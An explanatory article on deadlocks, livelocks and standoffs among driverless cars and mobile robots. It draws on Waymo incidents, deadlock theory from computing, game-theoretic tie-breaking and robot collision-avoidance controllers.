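# Deadlocks and standoffs among autonomous vehicles and robots

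## What it means for machines to block each other

On 6 December 2025, two driverless taxis touched at low speed while turning round on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third could not get past them. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* identified all three as belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Futurism's *Bumper to Bumper* describes a man in a high-visibility vest, apparently a Waymo employee, climbing into one of the cars and backing it up manually.

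Machines that share a space can each behave safely and still bring the group to a halt, because one machine's next move may depend on space that another occupies. In the extreme form, called a deadlock, each machine in a group waits for another in the group to move, so none ever does. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a dissertation on warehouse robots, traces the term's rise to the computer science of the 1970s, where it described programs that each held something another needed. The same idea applies to vehicles and robots if each patch of road or floor is treated as a resource that only one machine can hold at a time, and each machine as a program that keeps requesting the next patch.

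### The four conditions

Dijkstra's *Cooperating sequential processes*, in print by 1968, describes the computing version of this problem and calls it "the Deadly Embrace". Two programs share a computer's memory, and one can continue only if the other is killed first. In Dijkstra's example, the memory has 100 pages. One program has 40 pages and may need up to 80, while the other has 20 and may need up to 60. The remaining 40 pages are enough for either program to finish and return what it borrowed. If each program takes one more page, only 38 remain and each may still need 39, so the programs could deadlock even though both are still running.

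Two warehouse robots that enter a one-lane aisle from opposite ends are heading for a deadlock even while they are still metres apart and moving. They can avoid it only if one of them reverses.

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, set out four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to arise. They used a traffic jam as an illustration themselves, with cars as the tasks and road space as the resource. A smaller version fits inside one crossroads. Suppose that traffic drives on the right, divide the junction into quarters, and let four cars, all going straight on, enter at the same moment. The southbound car now stands in the north-west quarter and needs the south-west one. The eastbound car stands there, and needs the south-east quarter. The northbound car stands in that one and needs the north-east quarter, which the westbound car occupies while it needs the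 north-west quarter, where the southbound car is. All four conditions hold:

1. **Mutual exclusion.** Only one task at a time can use a resource. Two cars cannot fit in one quarter.
2. **Hold and wait.** Each task keeps what it has while it waits for more. A car cannot let go of its quarter before it gets the next, since it has to be somewhere.
3. **No preemption.** Nobody can take a resource away from the task that holds it. Coffman and colleagues add the proviso that no outside agent removes the cars, so a tow truck would break this condition.
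4. **Circular wait.** The tasks form a closed chain, each holding what the one before it needs. Here the chain runs once around the junction.

Removing any one of the listed conditions is enough to prevent deadlock, but on a road the first, mutual exclusion, must stay. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019), which describes a scheme for cars to ask one another's permission to cross, keeps mutual exclusion because it prevents collisions.

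For the other three conditions, Coffman and colleagues list remedies that have rough counterparts at the crossroads. A task can request everything it needs at once, which for a car means entering only when its whole path out is clear. This leaves some quarters empty while a car that could have used them waits. A task can also give back what it holds when it meets a refusal, which for a car means reversing. Or all tasks can take resources in one fixed order. If the quarters are numbered 1 to 4 counterclockwise from the north-west, three of the four cars already go from a lower number to a higher one. The westbound car goes from 4 to 1, so it would have to secure quarter 1 before entering quarter 4, which prevents the circular wait.

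### The wait-for graph

To see whether a circle exists, draw a dot for each car and an arrow from each car to the one it is waiting for. At the crossroads the arrows run from southbound to eastbound, to northbound, to westbound, and back to southbound. This diagram is a wait-for graph. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, whose testing tool finds such loops automatically in simulated traffic, define it for driverless cars as

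G_t = (V, E_t)

where V is the set of vehicles and E_t the set of arrows at time t, with an arrow i → j whenever vehicle i is waiting for vehicle j to move. A deadlock is a closed loop in E_t: i₁ → i₂ → … → i_k → i₁.

The smallest loop has two members. Cheng and colleagues give the example of one car going straight and another turning left across its path, where each stops to let the other go first. The patch of road that both need is empty and neither car is holding it, so the "hold and wait" condition fits this case badly. The graph fits it well, with two dots joined by two arrows in a loop. Deadlocks over occupied space and deadlocks over who goes first look alike to a bystander, but the second kind can be resolved by one car going, without any reversing.

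A loop does not always prove a deadlock. Coffman and colleagues report that, when their first three conditions hold, a loop is necessary and sufficient for deadlock if there is only one resource of each type. If several interchangeable units would do, a loop is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right. A second robot blocks the left side while it waits for the first to move, and a third is unloading on the right. The first two form a loop, but once the third finishes and leaves, the first can drive round the right side, which frees the second.

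### Other ways of getting nowhere

Most stopped traffic is not deadlocked, and some deadlock-like trouble involves no stopping at all.

In a *livelock*, agents keep moving or changing plans in response to each other but make no progress. Müller describes two storage machines heading for the same shelf. Each detects a possible collision and retreats to yield, then both return and the cycle repeats endlessly. Müller distinguishes livelock from oscillation, in which a pattern recurs, because livelocked machines can also make one evasive manoeuvre after another without repeating a pattern.

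In *starvation*, one machine keeps waiting while the others reach their destinations. For example, a car may be stuck at the end of a side street because traffic on the main road never leaves a gap.

*Gridlock* is a jam in which queues block one another's exits over a whole area. *System Deadlocks* gives a similar traffic example, in which cars fill the four sides of a square and the cars at each corner stop the next side from draining. In a *plain queue*, by contrast, five cars might stand behind a van that is unloading. The arrows of the wait-for graph all lead to the van, and the queue clears when the van drives off.

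In a *common-cause stop*, many vehicles halt because the same event or fault affects each of them. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Fortune (2025) reported Waymo cars stopping mid-ride across the city. Cars that stop on different streets because the traffic lights are out are not waiting for each other, so they are not deadlocked, although a street full of stationary robotaxis can look like a deadlock.

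Journalists tend to use *standoff* for any vehicles stopped facing each other. It describes a sight, and leaves the cause open.

Three questions distinguish most of these cases. Is any agent waiting for another that is, directly or through others, waiting for it? Would one agent's move free the rest? Would each agent have stopped if it had been alone?

| Case | A loop of waiting? | Would one move free the rest? | Would each have stopped alone? |
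|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock: four cars in a junction | Yes | Yes, if one backs out | No |
| Livelock: two machines at one shelf | Yes, though both keep moving | Yes, if one holds still or goes ahead | No |
| Starvation: car in a side street | No | Yes, if a driver on the main road leaves a gap | No |
| Gridlock: queues around a square | Yes, between queues | Seldom; a whole queue has to shorten | No |
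| Plain queue: cars behind a van | No | Yes, if the van leaves | Only the van |
| Common-cause stop: dark traffic lights | No | No | Yes |

The third question matters most when someone offers an incident as evidence of a failure to coordinate. If every car would have stopped on an empty street, coordination had little to do with it. This question is also the hardest to answer, because it concerns something that did not happen. Cheng and colleagues describe a related difficulty with the first question. Observers cannot tell what a stationary car is waiting for just by looking at it, and driving software, especially the kind built on deep learning, seldom makes the car's planned actions visible. Their tool has to infer the arrows from speeds and predicted paths, and a bystander's video provides even less information. Real incidents also mix the types. Two cars can deadlock while ten more queue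 behind them, and a car that has just touched another may well stop with nobody in its way.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort the demands on a system into two classes, safety and liveness, which Leslie Lamport first described in 1977. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity, illustrates both with traffic lights. The north–south and east–west lights must never be green together, and a red light must eventually turn green. For a fleet, safety means that no machines collide, and liveness means that every machine eventually reaches its destination.

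Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined safety and liveness precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treated a run of a system as an endless sequence of states. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at an identifiable moment, after which no continuation can satisfy it. A rule is a liveness property if no finite beginning of a run rules out satisfying it later. They proved that every property of such runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A system can satisfy one kind while violating the other, as when a fleet never leaves its depot and so avoids all collisions but never reaches its destinations.

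Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property and freedom from starvation as a liveness property. Deadlock falls under safety because it happens at a definite moment, when the loop closes, and the system cannot undo it from within. It also defeats liveness, since deadlocked cars never arrive, and that is the failure people on the street notice. In practice, an observer who knows what each car is waiting for can establish a deadlock immediately, but cannot establish starvation that way, because a gap in the traffic might come in the next second.

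Livelock raises the same difficulty, so engineers rely on warning signs. *db-LaCAM* (2025), a method for planning the movements of many robots, estimates each robot's remaining cost to its goal at each planning step and treats the robot as livelocked if the estimate alternately rises and falls. Checking whether a robot has returned to an earlier state works on a grid but less well on an open floor, where the planner counts it as a new state if the robot returns to the same spot facing another way.

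### Why space is harder than memory

An operating system can break a deadlock crudely. Coffman and colleagues describe aborting the deadlocked tasks one by one until the rest can run, or taking resources from whichever task this would set back least. Taking a processor away from a program does little harm, because the system saves the contents of a few registers, suspends the program and resumes it later.

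Software remedies for deadlock don't carry over well to physical machines. An operator can abort a robot's task, but the robot still takes up floor space, and if it is switched off, it stays there until somebody moves it. Restoring a saved state can't put a car back where it was ten seconds ago. The car has to drive there, and the space behind it has to be free. In the four-car junction, if the southbound car can back out, the westbound car leaves, then the northbound, then the eastbound. If another car has pulled up behind each of the four, none of them can back out until a car further back reverses first.

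Computer networks deal with clashing messages by exponential backoff, in which each sender pauses for a random time before trying again, with longer pauses after repeated clashes. Aoki and Rajkumar (2022), in *A-DRIVE*, a protocol for getting driverless cars out of deadlocks, argue that this suits vehicles poorly because giving way on a road is a slow physical manoeuvre. They want the choice of who reverses to depend on how far each car is from a passing place and whether other cars are behind it, since one car can back up far more easily than a column can. On a single-track road with no passing place, the nearest refuge is the entrance, which may be a long way off.

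### Who sorts it out

How a fleet avoids or escapes these blockages depends on who does the planning. A central planner is a single program that knows every robot's position and destination and assigns the routes. It suits warehouses, where one operator can control the floor, the robots and the software. It can look ahead for the kind of danger in Dijkstra's memory example and refuse a move that would leave no order in which all the robots can finish. Not all warehouses work this way. Müller studies mobile robots that make more of their own decisions and finds that they add flexibility but also raise the risk of deadlock.

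Each robotaxi has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive it without a human. This system plans the car's movements from what its own sensors detect, among human drivers whom no planner controls. Robotaxi fleets are no longer small. Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

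When a robotaxi cannot plan a way forward on its own, it has two fallbacks. The first is remote assistance, in which remote staff answer the car's queries or suggest what it should do. This differs from remote driving, in which a person steers the car from afar. California's 2026 rules set training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The second fallback is the minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The two can work together. Definitions in the California Code of Regulations that predate the 2026 rules allowed for a remote operator who could bring a car to that state. The terms are still changing. In May 2026, a proposed amendment to the draft United Nations rules on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs,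 replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

The minimal risk condition is a safety device in Alpern and Schneider's sense. It protects the people in and around one car but does nothing for liveness. A car that stops at the kerb is out of the way, but one that stops in a narrow lane still occupies road that other cars need, and they have to wait for a remote assistant or for someone to come and move it. Transport Topics reports that California's new rules also expand what companies must tell the state about immobilised vehicles, and allow the Department of Motor Vehicles to limit fleet sizes when public safety requires it.

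## Why identical, careful machines get stuck

Two driverless cars meet on a street where parked vehicles leave room for only one to pass. Either could pull into a gap to let the other through, and it hardly matters which one does. If each waits for the other, the wait-for graph describes the standoff but doesn't explain why the cars fail to end it when both would benefit. Part of the explanation comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and part from a proof about identical computers.

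### The go-or-yield game

Suppose that in each round both cars choose at the same moment whether to go or yield. The table gives illustrative scores for one car, and the other car's scores follow the same pattern.

| This car's choice | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −10 | 3 |
| Yield | 2 | 0 |

If one car goes and the other yields, the first scores 3 and the second, which loses a few seconds, scores 2. If both yield, neither moves, and if both go, they clash.

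If one car goes and the other yields, neither could score more by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty is that there are two such equilibria, one with each car going first, and the scores give no reason to choose one over the other. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this an anti-coordination game because the agents have to act differently. In the paper's simplest example, two robots are in the middle of a room with one charging bay on each side, and they succeed only if they pick different bays.

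Identical cars with nothing to tell them apart follow the same rule, so a designer cannot write "you go, you yield" into it. What remains is an equilibrium in which each car goes with the same probability p. Going and yielding must then score equally well on average, since otherwise a car would do better by always taking the higher-scoring choice:

- Going: 3(1 − p) − 10p = 3 − 13p
- Yielding: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p

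These are equal when 15p = 3, so p = 0.2. Both cars then yield in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of rounds, exactly one goes in 32%, and both go in 4%. At least one car moves in 36% of rounds, so it takes an average of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, rounds for a car to move. Each car's average score is 0.4, well below the 2 it would get by always yielding to a car that always went.

If a clash is ten times worse, at −100, and the other scores don't change, the same calculation gives 3 − 103p = 2p, and p falls to about 0.029.

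| Score for a clash | Chance that each car goes | Both yield | Average rounds until a car moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.2 | 64% | 2.8 |
| −100 | 0.029 | 94% | 18 |
| −1,000 | 0.003 | 99.4% | 168 |

If a clash scores −C, then p = 3/(C + 5), and for large C the wait grows almost in proportion to C. More caution therefore lengthens the standoff, even though both cars would score better if either one went and the other yielded than they do while stuck. The caution does add some safety, since the chance that the first movement is a clash drops from 11% to 1.4% when the score for a clash goes from −10 to −100.

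If anything, the model underestimates how long the cars wait. It ends the game with a payoff of 0 when both cars yield, although in fact they can try again. If they replay the round until somebody moves, with no penalty for waiting, a car that keeps yielding eventually gets 2, so going is worthwhile only if it also brings 2 on average. Setting 3 − 13p = 2 gives p = 1/13, and the average wait rises from 2.8 rounds to 6.8. With a clash at −100, it rises from 18 to 52. With a modest penalty for delay, the average wait would fall between the two figures in each case.

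All of this assumes that the cars choose their actions at random. A deterministic program always produces the same action from the same inputs and memory, so two cars running identical copies of one may never get out of a standoff.

### The symmetry argument

Two cars might be stopped at opposite ends of a narrow stretch of road, equally far from it, running the same deterministic program with the same contents in memory.

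1. Each car's sensors deliver the same picture: an identical car straight ahead, at the same distance, not moving.
2. The same program with the same memory and the same picture produces the same action in both cars.
3. After that action the cars are still alike. If one has moved forward a metre, so has the other, and both memories hold the same new entry.
4. The next moment therefore starts as the first did, and the steps repeat for ever.

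One car can go while the other yields only if they act differently at some step, but they act the same way at every step. This is true however good the program is. Each car can predict what the other will do, but both run the same model and get the same answer. A rule such as "wait five seconds, then go" makes both cars start at once, see each other start, and stop.

The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved an equivalent result for networks of identical computers in 1980. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* retells the argument with four processors in a ring that must elect a single leader. Processors on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state, so if one becomes leader, so does the other. Either the ring ends up with two leaders or the program never finishes.

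Real machines do not act at exactly the same instant, but in general this does not prevent them from getting stuck. Fokkink, in *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof for networks without a common clock. If all the nodes begin alike and one takes a step, the others can take the same step in turn, after which all of them are alike again. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, apply the same argument to a classic puzzle, the dining philosophers. Philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two chopsticks to eat. If every philosopher picks up the left one first, they are all stuck, much like the four cars in the crossroads. Lehmann and Rabin proved that no deterministic program can rule out deadlock if it is the same for every philosopher, all of them start alike, and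 there is no central memory or coordinator. The proof for machines that take turns is weaker than the one for machines in lockstep, because it shows only that an endless run is possible, not that it is certain.

Two identical machines deadlock if their shared program makes both wait. If it makes both move, they livelock, like Müller's two storage machines at one shelf. Livelock can also occur in a corridor. Suppose that two robots meet head-on, both a little nearer the south wall, and that their program steers towards the side with more room. Both swing north and block each other. Now the south side has more room, so both swing back. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of how robots handle doorways and similar tight spots, lists deadlock and oscillation as the likely results when two robots approach a narrow doorway with nothing to break the tie.

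If each robot in the corridor had turned to its own right instead, they would have passed without trouble. Identical behaviour causes problems only when the solution requires different roles. Qi and colleagues give an exact condition for this. If swapping the two agents leaves the description of the scene unchanged, identical deterministic strategies can only produce matching actions, so the agents must fail if no matching pair is acceptable. With the two charging bays, the acceptable pairs are left–right and right–left, neither of which matches.

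### Drawing lots

Lehmann and Rabin's solution was to give each philosopher a coin. The philosopher flips it to decide which chopstick to wait for first, picks that one up, and puts it down if the other is not free. All the philosophers still follow the same program, but their coins land differently, and the chance of a permanent deadlock is zero.

The same idea works for n cars waiting at a junction. If each goes with probability p in a given round, the chance that exactly one goes is

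n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1)

because any of the n cars may be the one that goes, it does so with probability p, and each of the other n − 1 stays put with probability 1 − p. If p is too low, nobody moves, and if it is too high, several cars start at once. The best value is p = 1/n. It gives a success rate of 50% per round for two cars and 42% for four, and however large n becomes, the rate never falls below 1/e, about 37%. Itai and Rodeh's simplest algorithm has each processor still in the running put itself forward with this probability.

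Random choices break ties even in cheap hardware. FireWire, a standard for connecting cameras and similar devices to computers, arranges the devices into a tree, and the last two may each send the other a request to be its parent. In Fokkink's description, each then randomly either resends its request immediately or waits a while for the other's.

Drawing lots has limits of its own:

- **No deadline.** Fokkink points out that a process can finish with probability 1 and still carry no guarantee of finishing. Coins can keep matching.
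- **No fairness.** Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers never all starve, but one of them can. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, found that the method fails when the sharing pattern is more tangled than a round table, and proposed random priorities instead.
- **The draws must be independent.** Two cars with the same random-number generator, started from the same seed, would draw the same numbers and be back in the symmetry argument.
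- **Clashes cost more on a road.** At p = 1/2, two cars both go in a quarter of all rounds. Two computers that clash lose a message, which they can send again.

The last limit explains why careful cars can't simply adopt the best value of p, but they can get round it by making a low-risk first move. A car that creeps forward half a metre can still brake if the other car creeps too. If the penalty for a clash then falls from 100 points to 1, the formula from the game gives p = 3/6 = 0.5, the best value for breaking a tie between two cars. In a simulation in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019), eight vehicles reach a symmetrical junction at the same moment and all stop. The program detects the deadlock, one vehicle accelerates slightly as a probe, and the others cross after it in clockwise order, with no central control. *Decision Making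 for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) uses a cruder version, also in simulation. If a deadlock persists into the next time step, each car that has noticed it may accelerate with probability 0.25, which happens to be the best value for four cars.

Cars with radios can avoid the trial and error. When several of them are waiting for each other before the stop line and nothing else determines who goes first, Aoki and Rajkumar have them set the order with random numbers. Two cars could pick the same number, but this is very unlikely if the range is large enough.

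### Ranks and conventions

Itai and Rodeh note that choosing a leader is easy when every machine has a unique number. The machine with the highest number can go first. But someone has to assign the numbers in advance, because identical machines cannot come up with different ones themselves, for the same reason that they cannot choose a leader. Each machine also has to learn the other's number, which is simple in a warehouse with one operator but much harder on a street.

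A fixed rank ignores circumstances. The lowest-ranked machine may wait all day, and the highest-ranked one goes first even when it is badly placed to do so. Qi and colleagues simulated two robot arms that had to carry cubes across the same table. Without coordination, the arms finished the task in 3 of 20 trials. Making one arm the permanent leader raised that to 11. But whenever the leader was delayed, the follower kept waiting for an arm that could not move, so the fixed rank itself caused a standstill.

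A convention such as keeping right needs neither numbers nor radio. It suits identical machines particularly well because each one does the same thing from its own point of view. *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules* (2009) treats the choice of side as a game in which people do well by matching each other. "Everyone left" and "everyone right" are both stable, and which one emerges is arbitrary. An even split is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because once slightly more than half the population keeps right, keeping right works better and the majority grows.

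Machines can also learn a convention through training. In *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno, 2025), robots learned by trial and error which way round to pass each other. They could observe one another's position, velocity and size but not their goals. The researchers measured this by the winding number, which is roughly how far and in which direction the line between two robots turns as they go by. In simulation and with real robots, this approach avoided deadlocks better than the comparison methods, especially in crowded and symmetrical scenes.

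Keeping right doesn't help two cars that meet on a one-lane road, because one of them has to go first. Conventions about who goes first also have gaps. If four cars reach a crossroads together and each must yield to the car on its right, each waits for another and none can go. Robot controllers with a built-in right-hand rule rely on the other robot having the same rule, and cars from different makers may not share rules. When Qi and colleagues simulated two vehicles committed to opposite conventions meeting on a narrow road, the vehicles failed in all 100 runs.

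### When the cars are not quite alike

No two real cars are ever in identical positions. One is always a few centimetres nearer the gap, or arrived a tenth of a second earlier, which rules out the perfect, endless symmetry of the proof. But a difference helps only if both cars detect it and draw the same conclusion from it.

Suppose two cars follow the rule "the nearer car goes first", and each car's estimate of the difference in distance has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 20 cm. If the cars are exactly level, they disagree about which is nearer half the time. They disagree 27% of the time when the true difference is 20 cm, and about 4% of the time when it is 40 cm. In half of the disagreements both cars go, and in the other half both yield.

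Qi and colleagues tested such a rule in their narrow-road simulation, giving right of way to the vehicle closer to the contested stretch. When both vehicles used the rule, they succeeded in 76% of 100 runs. The failures came when the vehicles were nearly, but not exactly, symmetrical. They were almost equally close to the stretch, so noise and delay could make them disagree about which had right of way.

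Caution widens this zone. To avoid both cars going at once, a designer may let a car go only if it measures itself as nearer by, say, 60 cm. With the same 20 cm error, a car that is truly 20 cm nearer will then go only about 2% of the time, so both cars will nearly always yield. The margin prevents almost all clashes but makes the cars wait instead, and it stretches the tie from a single point into a band more than a metre wide. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* also treats symmetry as a matter of degree. It measures the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity. The smaller the angle, the more the encounter resembles a contest for one doorway.

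A better approach is to let each car respond to the other continuously, so that a small difference grows. Qi and colleagues give each agent an "opinion" z, a number that might be positive for going and negative for yielding. In their charging-bay example the two opinions follow

dz₁/dt = −3z₁ + 3 tanh(3(z₁ − z₂))

dz₂/dt = −3z₂ + 3 tanh(3(z₂ − z₁))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Subtract the second equation from the first and write D for z₁ − z₂. While D is small, it grows at a rate of about 15D, which is exponential growth, and the opinions soon settle near 1 and −1, one for each role. Neither agent needs a message from the other, because each can estimate the other's opinion from how it moves. In the narrow-road simulation this method succeeded in all 100 runs against a copy of itself, and in all 100 against every other strategy tried. Those are strong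 results, but for two vehicles and a choice between two options. Qi and colleagues say that with more than two agents the method no longer guarantees that they will settle into complementary roles.

The symmetry argument applies even here. If D starts at exactly zero, it stays at zero, so the guarantee covers almost every starting point but not all. The smaller D is at the start, the longer it takes to grow. Each halving of its starting value adds the same short delay, so the total delay has no upper limit.

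### Buridan's principle

That delay is an example of a general limit. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that no mechanism can guarantee to choose between separate options within a fixed time if its choice depends on a continuously varying input. The name comes from the fable of a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay.

In Lamport's model, the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the donkey starts at x, between 0 and 1 inclusive. Lamport assumes that the donkey's position after t seconds depends continuously on x, meaning that a tiny change in the start makes only a tiny change in the result. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there. So as x goes from 0 to 1, the donkey's position at time t must pass through every value in between. For some range of starting points, then, it has reached neither bale after t seconds. This holds for every t, however long, so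 from some starting points the donkey would starve before reaching a bale.

People usually propose a way around this problem, and Lamport answers two such proposals. The first is to add a rule such as "if in doubt, stop", but the driver must then decide whether there is doubt, and that decision has its own borderline cases. The second is to rely on noise, since random vibration will knock a ball off a knife edge. Lamport replies that vibration is just as likely to keep a falling ball on the edge. Lamport and Palais (2017) add that noise can make it impossible to predict which inputs will cause a long delay, but cannot remove the possibility of one.

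In terms of safety and liveness, the principle means that a designer can guarantee that a car able to stop will avoid a collision, but not that it will make its choice by a deadline. Lamport's example is a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who has to pass it on the left or the right. At constant speed, some starting positions lead into the tree. A driver who is free to stop can avoid the tree by slowing down as the choice gets closer, but may then sit in front of it for any length of time. Similarly, two people walking towards each other can be sure of not colliding, but not of getting past each other by any particular moment.

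How much this matters in practice depends on speed. Lamport notes that in a well-designed circuit the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with time, so computer engineers can nearly eliminate the problem by allowing a little extra time. An undecided circuit is almost certainly not the reason a driverless car stands in a street for several minutes. Two cars reacting to each other take much longer to break a tie. If they have an even chance of breaking it in each round, about one meeting in a thousand is still unresolved after ten rounds. Ten rounds take a tiny fraction of a second for a pair of circuits, but half a minute for two cars that each need three seconds to creep forward, notice the other and brake, while other traffic pulls up behind them.

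## Robots that steer around each other without a central planner

Mobile robots on an open floor rarely agree explicitly on who goes first. Each one senses its neighbours many times a second and adjusts its own velocity to avoid hitting them, and these adjustments determine the order in which they pass. This usually works, but the robots can sometimes come to rest just short of each other. For one widely studied kind of controller, the exact cause can be derived mathematically.

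### Velocity obstacles

Fiorini and Shiller proposed the velocity obstacle in 1998. It contains every velocity that would make robot A hit robot B if A held that velocity and B kept its current one. These velocities form a cone, and A chooses the velocity outside the cone that is closest to the one it prefers.

The assumption about B causes trouble when B runs the same program. Both robots swerve, which makes their straight paths safe again, so both swing back. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) describes the method as prone to oscillation and credits van den Berg and colleagues with a reciprocal form, first published in 2008, that avoids it. Each robot in this version assumes that the other will do half of the avoiding.

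The 2011 version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), finds the smallest change in two robots' relative velocity that would prevent a collision. Each robot makes at least half of that change, so if the pair needs a change of 0.4 m/s, each contributes at least 0.2. For each neighbour, a robot rules out all velocities on one side of a straight line, then quickly calculates the best velocity that remains. According to *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023), the arrangement of these lines often causes deadlocks. In tight spaces, the lines can exclude every velocity except those close to zero.

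### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a number, computed from the robots' positions, that stays at or above zero while they are safe. Grover and colleagues use

h = ‖p_i − p_j‖² − D_s²

for robots i and j, where p_i and p_j are their positions and D_s is the smallest distance allowed between them. The controller requires h to shrink no faster than γh per second. Robots that are far apart may therefore approach each other quickly, but they have to slow down as the margin runs out.

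Many times a second, each robot solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u_i − û_i‖²

subject to (p_j − p_i) · u_i ≤ (γ/4)(‖p_i − p_j‖² − D_s²) for every other robot j

- **u_i** is the velocity that robot i will take, the unknown in the problem.
- **û_i** is its preferred velocity, k_i(g_i − p_i), where g_i is its goal and k_i sets how strongly it heads there.
- **(p_j − p_i) · u_i** measures how fast robot i moves towards robot j, multiplied by the distance between them.
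- **γ** sets how quickly the robots may use up their safety margin. The condition on h allows the pair γ/2, and each robot takes half of that.

The robot chooses, from the velocities that satisfy the safety condition, the one closest to its preferred velocity. This makes safety a hard constraint but progress toward the goal only a preference, so the robot is not guaranteed to ever arrive.

### Two robots head-on

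Suppose two robots face each other 3 m apart, each with a goal 5 m ahead, beyond the other robot. Let D_s be 1 m and γ be 1 per second, and let each robot's preferred speed in m/s be half its remaining distance in metres. Each robot's preferred speed is 2.5 m/s at the start, but when they are D metres apart, the constraint limits each to (D² − 1)/(4D) m/s.

| Gap between the robots | Fastest approach allowed to each |
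|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.67 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.05 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 |

The gap after t seconds is √(1 + 8e^(−t)) metres. It shrinks to 1.03 m after five seconds and is within a millimetre of the safety distance after ten. By then both robots have effectively stopped, each still 4 m from its goal.

The constraint limits only movement towards the other robot, so the robot is free to step aside. But its preferred velocity is now 2 m/s straight ahead. Standing still differs from that by 2 m/s, which counts as 2² = 4 in the sum to be minimised, while moving sideways at 0.5 m/s counts as 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. A few seconds of sidestepping would open the way to the goal, but the calculation covers only the present instant, so each robot stands still.

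Grover and colleagues show that every such deadlock is a balance of forces:

k_i(g_i − p_i) + ½ Σ μ_ij (p_i − p_j) = 0

The first term is the pull towards the goal. The second is the combined push from robots exactly D_s away. The multiplier μ_ij acts like the stiffness of a spring between robots i and j. In the example, the pull is 2, μ is 4 and the push is ½ × 4 × 1 = 2 in the opposite direction.

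### When it happens, and a way out

Grover and colleagues prove that two robots will always deadlock if they and their goals all lie on one line and each robot's goal is further away than the other robot's starting point. This holds however strongly each robot is pulled toward its goal, because unequal pulls only make the two reach their speed limits at different times, and they still stop at the safety distance. Grover and colleagues also prove that three robots with equally strong pulls will deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each has to cross to the far side.

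Two real robots on an open floor would seldom deadlock this way. The deadlocked positions make up a vanishingly small share of all possible positions, and pairs of wheeled robots in the experiments got stuck only if they began in perfect alignment. Sensor noise made that alignment so hard to achieve that the researchers started the two-robot hardware test from a staged deadlock. Three robots, however, deadlocked in the laboratory without staging while running the ordinary controller, and a person had to intervene.

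The number of ways to get stuck also grows quickly with the number of robots. Each pattern of deadlock is defined by which robots stand at the safety distance from which others. Two robots have one possible pattern, three have 4 and four have 18. N robots have at least ½(N + 1)(N − 1)! patterns, which is nearly two million for ten robots.

A small random nudge gets deadlocked robots moving, but the controller that led them into the deadlock then takes over again and may lead them back. Grover and colleagues instead switch between three controllers:

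1. The robots run the ordinary controller until their speeds fall almost to zero while they are still away from their goals.
2. They circle around their common midpoint, keeping exactly D_s apart, until they have swapped places.
3. They head straight for their goals, with no need for the safety constraint, because from here on the distance between them never decreases.

The proof shows that two robots reach their goals and do not deadlock again, provided the goals are more than D_s apart. It extends to three robots if all of them are at the safety distance from one another. It does not account for walls, so it does not cover two robots stuck in a doorway, where they have no room to circle.

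### Doorways and the two-to-one rule

Chandra and colleagues use the term *social mini-game* for an encounter in which the robots' preferred paths conflict for a period and no equally good alternative avoids the conflict. These encounters typically happen at doorways, narrow corridors and crossings. People handle them by adjusting speed. One person slows just enough for the other to go first, and both stay on their paths.

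To copy this, the controller needs a liveness condition, a rule about progress to set beside the rule about safety. Suppose that two robots of length l are both a distance d from a doorway and approach it at speed v. If one of them speeds up by a factor ζ, its tail clears the doorway after (d + l)/ζv seconds, while the other robot arrives after d/v seconds. The first is out of the way in time if

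ζ ≥ 1 + l/d

For a robot half a metre long, a speed ratio of 1.25 between the two robots is enough at 2 m from the doorway, but at half a metre the ratio must be 2. Chandra and colleagues adopt the second figure as their rule, so one robot must move at least twice as fast as the other. The controller predicts a deadlock when the angle from the previous section, which measures how symmetrical an encounter is, falls below about 0.3 radians, or 18 degrees.

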